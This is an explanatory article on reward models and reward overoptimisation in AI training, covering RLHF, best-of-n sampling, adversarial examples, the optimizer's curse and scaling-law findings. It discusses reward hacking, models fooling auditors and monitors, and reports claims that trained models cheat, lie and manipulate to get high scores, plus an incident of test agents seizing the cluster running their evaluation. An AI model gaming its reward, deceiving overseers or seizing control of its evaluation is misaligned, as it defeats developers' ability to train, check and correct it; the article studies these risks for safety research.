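# Adversarial robustness and proxy gaming: why reward models must withstand the systems trained against them

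## How a model comes to be trained against another model's score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output with one number, an estimate of how much people would like that output. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other AI systems, and to choose among their outputs. Because the estimate is sometimes wrong, training or selecting for high scores can produce outputs that score well but don't help people. Adversarial robustness would prevent this, because a robust model gives correct outputs even on inputs that a person or a search process has picked to make it fail.

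Suppose a user asks a chatbot for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The chatbot writes a list, and the reward model scores it as a response to that request, giving it, say, 1.3. A second list, with vaguer advice, scores 0.4. Training then adjusts the chatbot to make answers like the first more likely. No person looks at either list. The request is a sample prompt from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI described InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the chatbot is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

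Training a system can require more scoring than people can do themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for simulated robots and Atari games, where a system may need thousands of hours of experience. They instead showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair. A reward model fitted to their choices scored everything else, so people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a backflip, which people recognise easily but nobody knew how to specify in a formula.

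Human scoring is even slower for language models, because reading an answer takes longer than watching a two-second clip. OpenAI had about 40 contractors, and each InstructGPT training run produced 256,000 answers. At a minute per answer, reading them all would take more than 4,200 hours, and the run would have to pause after every batch of 512 while people caught up. For specialist work, qualified readers are also scarce. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which deals with document search in financial services, starts from the fact that experts have too little time to give feedback at the scale reinforcement learning needs.

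### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. People are asked only which of two outputs is better because their ratings are inconsistent, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Two people can agree that one answer beats another but disagree on whether it deserves a six or an eight. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model started out as a language model. Researchers replaced its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a number.

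Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected))

Here R(x, chosen) is the score for the answer to prompt x that the person preferred, and R(x, rejected) is the score for the other answer. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person picks the first answer over the second. This comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

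If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gave a 73% chance to the choice the person made. The loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The correction is also larger, because the gradient on the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.73 with the scores swapped and 0.27 in the original case.

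The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. The loss also directly constrains the reward model only on answers that somebody compared. Its scores for very different answers depend on how the network happens to generalise.

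OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. That was a respectable result on the comparisons themselves, since the contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

### The training objective

Once there is a reward model, developers train the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

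average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is taken over prompts x and the policy's answers y. Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is its starting point. For InstructGPT, π₀ was a language model already trained to imitate contractors' answers. Developers choose the constant β.

The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

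The KL term pulls the other way. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it began:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the starting model have identical distributions, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) and the policy makes each one twice as probable as the starting model did. The logarithm of the ratio between the answer's two probabilities is 200 × 0.69, or about 139. OpenAI multiplied this logarithm by a coefficient, β, of 0.02, so the answer would lose about 2.8 points of reward.

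There are two reasons to penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point. A policy that stays close keeps most of its original abilities, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. It also keeps writing the sort of text the reward model learned to score, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives as a purpose of the penalty.

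The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β). If β is 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e⁵, or about 148. A real training run may not reach this solution, but small differences in score can still change an answer's probability greatly, and some of those differences will be the reward model's mistakes.

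The method worked well enough that others adopted it. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had not been trained this way. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

### Best-of-n, and judges in place of reward models

An optimiser is any process that searches for high-scoring outputs, and reinforcement learning is one example. The simplest optimiser, best-of-n sampling, involves no training. A developer draws n answers to the same prompt from a model, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring answer. Meta also used this method to make training data, fine-tuning its Llama 2 model on the highest-scoring answers.

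Beirami and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, or one half for a single draw and less than one in a thousand for ten. Picking the winner amounts to sampling from a new policy, so best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the original model. Researchers had long put it at log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper limit, and that it is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. The limit is about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. Each further 2.3 nats or so takes ten times as many samples.

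Much current training uses a judge instead of a purpose-built reward model. A judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade outputs, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics alongside human feedback and automatic checks as sources of reward for language models. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubrics can be used for open-ended tasks, but they depend heavily on the judge. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for instance, a model learns to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the average becomes the reward, alongside an automatic check for part of the data. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), developers usually treat the choice of judge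 as an implementation detail and use a single fixed model. The policy is then trained as InstructGPT was, against one learned scorer that stands in for what people want.

Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied it to reward models, using "overoptimization" for the point at which raising the score further starts to worsen results on the true objective. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for its designers' goal. Raising the proxy's score without serving that goal is called proxy gaming, or reward hacking.

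### Adversarial examples

Researchers had found a related problem in image classifiers some years earlier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a panda photograph by amounts too small for the eye to notice. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An adversarial example is an input like this, found by search, that makes a model err badly.

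The search took little computation. For each pixel value, the researchers computed whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the classifier's error, then moved every value by the same tiny step in the harmful direction. They explained that this works because the steps add up. A simple linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. With 100,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, the sum shifts by 7, though no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its steps aren't chosen to push the sum in one direction, so their effects mostly cancel.

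The standard definition of robustness follows from this setting. A classifier is robust at an input x, within a limit ε, if it gives the correct label for every altered input x + δ in which no entry of δ is larger than ε in size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) turned the definition into a training problem. One first specifies a set S of allowed changes, and then looks for the parameters θ that solve

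minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's best move against a given input, and the outer minimum is the defender's reply, averaged over the data.

Small changes are convenient to study because the correct label stays the same, as when invisible noise is added to a picture of a panda. But an input can be adversarial without being a small change to another input, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for any image that a classifier would label with high confidence. They found pictures that no person could recognise as anything, but that the networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. Training a policy against a reward model is more like this unrestricted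 search, because the policy writes whole answers and nothing but the KL penalty keeps them near an answer that somebody has labelled.

### Accuracy on a test set and accuracy under search

Developers normally check a reward model by counting how many held-out human comparisons it gets right. The 69.6% for InstructGPT measures this accuracy on answers from the same source as the training data. Most of these answers came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. An optimiser instead finds the answers that score highest, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

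A reward model can be far less accurate on the answers an optimiser selects than on random answers. Suppose a model judges 99.9% of random answers correctly but gives the remaining 0.1%, which are faulty, higher scores than all the others. Best-of-1,000 sampling will select a faulty answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens 63% of the time. The model is therefore right about only 37% of the selected answers.

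One type of image classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues tested got about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits wrong and 89.4% of adversarially altered ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored high and another scored low. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the best performers on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

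## The argument that reward models must be adversarially robust

The idea that a reward model must withstand the system it trains goes back at least to 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, described a learning system's relationship with its reward function as adversarial. The system keeps searching for ways to get a high reward, while the reward function stays fixed. As one remedy, the paper suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for situations that the system treats as rewarding but that people would rate poorly.

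*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, proposed robustness as the remedy for proxy gaming. If one neural network defines what counts as a good outcome and developers train another to maximise its output, the second can raise its score by exploiting errors in the first, much as an attacker does with adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that researchers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes. They also wanted better monitoring, such as anomaly detectors that flag suspicious behaviour while an agent is running.

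A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that if a reward model is hard enough to game, the optimiser will have to pursue the real objective. In March 2023, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI extended the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* to any model that developers use to train or check another one.

Put together, the argument runs like this:

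1. A reward model learned from data is wrong about some outputs.
2. An optimiser that is rewarded by the model's score gains by finding outputs that the model overrates.
3. If those outputs are hard enough to find, the optimiser will raise the score by producing better outputs instead.

Developers should therefore make overrated outputs hard to find, which means making the reward model adversarially robust.

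### Errors, and what an optimiser gains from them

Reward models almost certainly make errors. They learn from a limited set of comparisons, and much of what people care about is hard to measure. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system that performed a non-trivial task and had withstood a well-resourced attack.

But some errors matter much more than others. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model assigns +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it also assigns +3 for circling the block when somebody has put certain stickers on the road signs. A car that maximises this reward will circle the block and make its passenger late, but it would still lose reward by crashing. For some purposes, it may be enough for a reward model to score catastrophes correctly, even if people can exploit its errors on minor matters.

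Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both favour high-scoring answers whether or not the scores are deserved, so an optimiser can exploit a reward model's errors without detecting them. However, a flaw affects training only if the policy writes an answer that triggers it.

### Whether making gaming harder improves behaviour

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an optimiser will pursue the real objective once gaming is hard enough. This is true almost by definition for a perfect reward model, because if a model scores every possible output correctly, the highest-scoring output is also the best one. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a "fully adversarially robust" model of human values should be safe to optimise. But nobody has such a model, so the argument depends on whether partial robustness gives a partial benefit.

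Hendrycks and Mazeika support their view with an analogy to computer security, where removing vulnerabilities makes attacks harder and therefore rarer and weaker. They don't expect to eliminate the risk. The analogy is imperfect, because an attacker who meets better defences can give up, whereas a training algorithm moves towards whatever raises the score most easily, whether that is honest improvement or gaming. Where good answers are easy to find, a modest obstacle to gaming may be enough. On a task that the policy can't yet do, even a difficult exploit may be the easiest way to a higher score. If the policy finds neither good answers nor an exploit, its score stops rising.

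At the optimum of the training objective, even a small advantage in score greatly multiplies an answer's odds. Suppose one in a billion of the starting model's answers is an exploit that scores 0.5 more than the rest, which are all good. If the penalty coefficient β is 0.02, as it was for InstructGPT, the extra score multiplies the exploits' odds by e^(0.5/0.02), or about 72 billion, so exploits outnumber good answers by about 72 to one.

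If the developers find and fix 99% of the exploits, the remaining 1% still make up about 42% of the policy's answers. If they instead leave every exploit in place but cut its advantage from 0.5 to 0.3, exploits fall to about 0.3% of answers. In this example, making the reward model's errors smaller reduces exploitation far more than making them less frequent.

Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, which reduces the risk. An InstructGPT run produced 256,000 answers. If all of them came from the starting model, the chance of seeing even one of those one-in-a-billion exploits would be about 1 in 3,900, and training can't reinforce an exploit that never appears. But the policy changes during training, and it can reach a rare exploit gradually, through a series of answers that are each slightly more overrated than the last. A reward model that is robust enough for one training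 run may also fail in a longer run or against a more capable policy.

Penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of three lectures that Paul Christiano gave in November 2026, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons. If the summary is right, closing off obvious exploits may make gaming harder to notice without making it rarer or bringing the policy closer to the intended goal.

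A defence can make a network look more secure than it is. FAR.AI cites a 2017 study by Papernot and colleagues, who found that some networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs were robust only in a tiny region around each input. Standard attacks on these networks failed, but adversarial examples made for a different network still fooled them. A developer who tests a reward model with only one kind of attack could similarly overestimate how hard it is to game.

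What counts as "hard enough" therefore depends on how capable the optimiser is, how long it searches and how difficult the honest alternative is. FAR.AI proposed comparing how quickly models' robustness and abilities improve as they grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between the exploits a policy can find and those a reward model can withstand will widen.

### How a policy differs from an ordinary attacker

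Most research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who can change an input only slightly, but a policy trained against a reward model isn't limited this way. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about malware, which doesn't have to resemble a particular harmless program to evade a detector. Keeping changes small matters most when a person might notice a large one, and Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that there may be no person checking the policy's outputs.

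The policy also gets many attempts. FAR.AI classifies attackers by what they know about their target. A black-box attacker has only a general idea of how the target works, a grey-box attacker can submit inputs and see the results, and a white-box attacker has the weights and source code. A policy in reinforcement learning has grey-box access, because training uses the reward model's scores but not its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to defend an unreleased model against an attacker who can query it only a few times. Training can't limit the policy to a few queries, because the policy needs a score for every answer it learns from.

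Exploiting a reward model doesn't require malice, or even intelligence. FAR.AI notes that the "adversary" may be just gradient descent, the routine procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. Many algorithms that find adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they defeat. In FAR.AI's experiments with the game of Go, a program that started by playing at random learned to beat a far stronger one by exploiting its blind spots.

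In other respects a policy is easier to defend against than a human attacker. Someone attacking an image classifier may benefit from any wrong label, but a policy benefits only when the reward model scores an answer too high. If the model scores a good answer too low, the policy becomes less likely to give it, but this doesn't create an exploit. Developers can therefore reduce overscoring by giving low scores to unfamiliar answers, though this also discourages some good new ones.

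Developers also control the attacker, which a bank or an email provider can't do. They choose the policy's starting point, decide how long it trains and can read everything it writes. FAR.AI proposes using this control to make the reward model's task easier, by periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and training it again with the latest version of the reward model. An exploit that worked once would then do no lasting damage, provided the updated reward model no longer rewarded it. If the retrained policy were very different from the previous one, that might be a sign that the previous one had been exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

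### Main systems and their helpers

FAR.AI calls an AI system that acts in the world, for example by talking to users, the main system. It calls any other model that developers use to train or check the main system a helper, so a reward model is one kind of helper. Most proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on helpers and may fail if the main system can exploit them.

FAR.AI worries more about flaws in helpers than in the main system, because a helper that can be fooled during training may prevent the main system from ever acquiring good intentions. If a well-intentioned main system can be fooled, outsiders may trick it into doing harm, but it might be able to fix the weakness itself.

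FAR.AI rated five approaches on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The ratings are subjective and are not based on experiments.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
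| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive depends mainly on whether the main system learns from the helper's output. When the helper is a reward model, it does, and the whole purpose of training is to raise the score that the reward model gives. The same is true of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. These methods are meant to stop the main system from tricking people, but they don't protect against an output that fools both the people and the AI that assists them.

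Imitation learning trains the main system to reproduce examples of human behaviour. There is no score to inflate, and the nearest equivalent to gaming is fitting the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. However, the resulting system is only about as capable as the people it copies.

Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit. A model trained to imitate people answers a hard question by putting simpler questions to copies of itself, and developers then train a new model to imitate the combined result. FAR.AI rated the model's incentive to exploit its copies' weaknesses as low, because it has good reason to avoid questions that would make them fail. It rated the model's ability to do so as high, because a model is well placed to identify its own weaknesses. One bad answer could also spread through the rest of the tree of questions.

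Auditing tools include tests that try to provoke bad behaviour and methods for inspecting a network's internal workings. Even if developers don't train on the results, they may still select for models that fool the audits. Few companies would throw away an expensive model because it failed one audit. They are more likely to adjust the training and test again. After several rounds, they may end up with a model that passes without being any safer, much as researchers can overfit to a test set they consult too often. A model that knows audits are coming might also try to pass them deliberately.

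The table shows why a better reward model is only one possible response. Developers can make helpers more robust, or they can limit the damage a fooled helper does, which FAR.AI calls fault-tolerant alignment. Computer security similarly combines fixing a program's bugs with limiting what the program is allowed to do. Developers could, for example, keep the main system from querying its auditors, or use several very different helpers and treat an alarm from any one of them as a warning. Several similar helpers would add less protection, since an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others.

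FAR.AI preferred fault tolerance as a research priority because robustness had already received much attention and shown only modest progress. It estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI arrived, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These were the group's own guesses in early 2023, but they imply that any plan relying on robust helpers would probably lack them when transformative AI arrived.

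### Whether an AI system should aim at a score at all

Some alignment researchers accept that a capable optimiser will exploit its scorer, but they take the more radical view that developers should stop trying to build a scorer that nothing can fool and instead avoid building agents that try to fool it.

Their target is an agent whose main or only aim is a high rating from some grader. The grader might be a reward model, a simulated person or a formula within the agent that rates its plans. The agent looks for plans that get high ratings, whatever the grader is supposed to measure, and a plan that fools the grader can get the highest rating. Simple goals are no safer than complicated ones. A grader that rates plans for planting flowers still has to be right about every plan the agent can think of, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

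A thought experiment illustrates the alternative. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, she gets him to care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour, and he is called evaluation-child. In the other, she gets him to care about hard work and good behaviour themselves, and he is called value-child.

At first the two act alike. Then evaluation-child learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans slightly higher when they involve spending time near the teacher, though she isn't aware of the reason. He starts to work a little less and spend more time near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan top marks. Value-child could think of the same tricks, but they wouldn't help him work hard, so he would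 have no reason to use them.

Value-child still uses evaluations to choose between plans, like someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds the most fun. Problems start when a high evaluation becomes the aim, because a plan that corrupts the evaluation then counts as a success.

The objection also distinguishes training an agent with a grader from producing an agent that cares about the grader's scores. During training, a high score changes the agent's parameters so that whatever led to the score becomes more likely. Suppose developers reward a robot each time they see it touch a diamond. The robot might learn to seek diamonds and have no interest in the reward. On this view, an imperfect grader can still be useful for training, as long as the agent doesn't come to treat high scores as its goal.

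This objection weakens the case for robust reward models but doesn't remove it, because training is itself an optimiser and reinforces answers that the reward model overrates, whatever goals the policy learns. If the objection holds, a reward model would not have to score accurately every plan that a highly intelligent agent could invent. It would only have to score the outputs that come up in training accurately often enough to teach the intended lesson, which is still difficult but a much smaller task.

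Critics reply that learned values can be wrong too. Instead of value-child, the mother might get a boy who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Likewise, developers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones might reward a robot for making pictures, and the robot might come to value them. A capable agent is good at finding plans that serve its values, so a small error in those values could have large consequences. The critics argue that any powerful AI system will strongly favour some plans over others, so every method of building one has to make sure that it favours the right ones.

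Defenders of the objection answer that values needn't be perfect. Two pupils can both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning. Defenders add that an agent that truly wants diamonds will try not to fool itself, since fooling itself produces fewer diamonds. This is a good answer if the agent has roughly the right idea of a diamond and is only missing some details, but it is less convincing if the idea itself is wrong. An agent that counts cheap imitations as diamonds would see making millions of them as a clever way to get what it wants, even though its developers would consider it an exploit. Critics also point out that people, who seem to have values of this kind, fall for scams, join cults, and sometimes reason their way into strange ideologies without anyone deceiving them.

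The two sides are closer on what developers should do during training. To instil the right values, developers have to notice when they are rewarding the wrong thing, and a reward model that is hard to fool would help them do that. The two sides disagree more about the finished agent, and about whether anyone can reliably produce one that doesn't care about its ratings.

Christiano's lectures suggest that current methods don't reliably do so. In Wiblin's summary, today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and no available remedy is dependable yet. That would make them more like evaluation-child than value-child, even though their developers were only using scores to teach them. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano telling the audience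 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He sits on the OpenAI Foundation board but was speaking for himself. His forecast depends on much more than reward models, including how fast AI progresses and how governments respond.

One of his main examples was an incident, described by Christiano and Wiblin, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Making a scorer harder to fool does not protect it from agents that control the computers it runs on.

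## Why optimisation selects for the proxy's errors

An optimiser favours outputs that the reward model overrates, even if the model's errors are random and its scores are too low as often as too high. The highest of several noisy scores usually belongs to an output that is both good and overrated, so the true quality of that output tends to be lower than its score.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the option with the highest estimate. People who follow such recommendations should expect to be disappointed on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be an average of 0.85 more than the chosen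 project is worth.

The shortfall is smaller when the options differ more, because the option that scores highest is then usually the best one. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the shortfall at 0.54 when the projects' true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. They had originally reported 0.22 for one standard deviation, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly than they first thought.

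AI systems that improve themselves by trial and error have the same problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on questions not used in the process. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Larger question sets help because chance errors average out. A reward model's errors are harder to remove because it usually gives an answer the same mistaken score every time.

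### A worked example

Suppose every answer has a true value V, and a reward model gives it the score

P = V + E

where E is the model's error. Let V and E be independent, each with a normal distribution that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between P and V is then 0.71. Given two random answers, the model prefers the better one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.71)/π, or 75%. That is slightly above the 72.4% that InstructGPT's reward models achieved.

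Among answers with a given score, the average true value is

average of V given P = P · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = P/2

The true value V and the error E vary equally, so each accounts for half of a high score on average. The answer chosen by best-of-100 sampling has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. With 10,000 draws, these rise to 5.45 and 2.72. Extra draws still raise the average true value, but only half as much as they raise the average score.

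Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates using Bayesian statistics, which in this example means halving every score. The developer would then know what to expect from the winner, but the winner would be the same, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order.

Gao and colleagues derived the same formula for reward models. They pointed out that if the errors were only ordinary noise, a higher score would always mean a higher true value on average. Optimisation can do harm only if the errors have some other structure, but a rare fault is enough.

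Suppose one answer in 10,000 is faulty, with a true value of −2 but a reward model score of 10. All other answers are as before. The table shows averages for the winning answer and the upper bound on KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, that Beirami and colleagues proved for best-of-n.

| Draws (n) | KL limit (nats) | Chance that the winner is faulty | Score | True value | True value without the fault |
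|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.62 | 1% | 3.61 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 10% | 5.10 | 1.88 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | 8.33 | −0.26 | 2.72 |

The average true value peaks at a little over 1.9, with around 500 draws. Beyond about 8,500 draws, the winner is worse on average than an answer picked at random. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement.

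An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss the fault. Only about two in every 10,000 random pairs contain a faulty answer, so the fault lowers pairwise accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points. A test with 10,000 pairs has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

Making the reward model more accurate in general doesn't help much either. Halving the standard deviation of the ordinary error raises pairwise accuracy from 75% to 85%, but if the fault remains, the winner of 10,000 draws has an average true value of about zero, no better than a random answer. Removing the fault without reducing the ordinary error raises the average to 2.72.

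An ordinary modelling error can be enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model of a treatment's effect is accurate and well calibrated on the available data. The treatment with the highest predicted benefit lies at the end of the range, where data are sparse, and none of that benefit is real. Testing the model on separate data from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because those data also include few examples near the treatment that optimisation selects.

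### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring this effect with human judges is expensive, because researchers have to estimate answers' true quality at many stages of optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against each proxy while tracking the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

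The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the curves well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a gold score of zero. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation improves answers at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation then reduces the score. Both constants depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data.

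Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The best-of-n formula, which they chose using results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

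The formulas also show how far optimisation can go past the peak before all the gains are lost. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. In the worked example, the score falls much faster, from its peak at about 5.2 nats to zero at about 8. One would expect a slower decline from a proxy with many errors of different sizes than from one with a single severe fault.

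The worked example also explains why the square root of KL appears. The highest of n normally distributed scores grows roughly as the square root of log n, and best-of-n's KL divergence is roughly log n, so the winning score is roughly proportional to d.

Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start, much as it halves the gain in the worked example. They attribute most of the gold score's later decline, which β describes, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true in training, and then keep rewarding length when it no longer improves the answer.

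Larger proxies had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came almost entirely from less overoptimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

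There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. This is more encouraging than the worked example, where tests on random pairs reveal almost nothing about the fault. However, all the proxies learned in much the same way from the same kind of data, so their rare faults may have become less common as their overall accuracy improved. A different training method could change overall accuracy without changing how common the rare faults are, or the reverse.

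The policy's size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out performing better. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against the worry that more capable policies exploit a reward model faster, though it comes from only two sizes, and both models were far weaker than today's. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

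Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to overoptimise. It changes the policy in many small steps, and some of the change has nothing to do with reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. Their results were more alike at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

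For the same reason, a KL penalty may be less protective than it seems. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score, so its effect on true quality was like that of stopping training earlier. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

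### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the exact solution to the usual training objective, which gives each answer's probability in terms of its reward. Solving for the reward instead, with β now standing for the penalty coefficient, gives:

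R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant that is the same for every answer to x

The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, which developers can train with the same loss they would use for a separate one.

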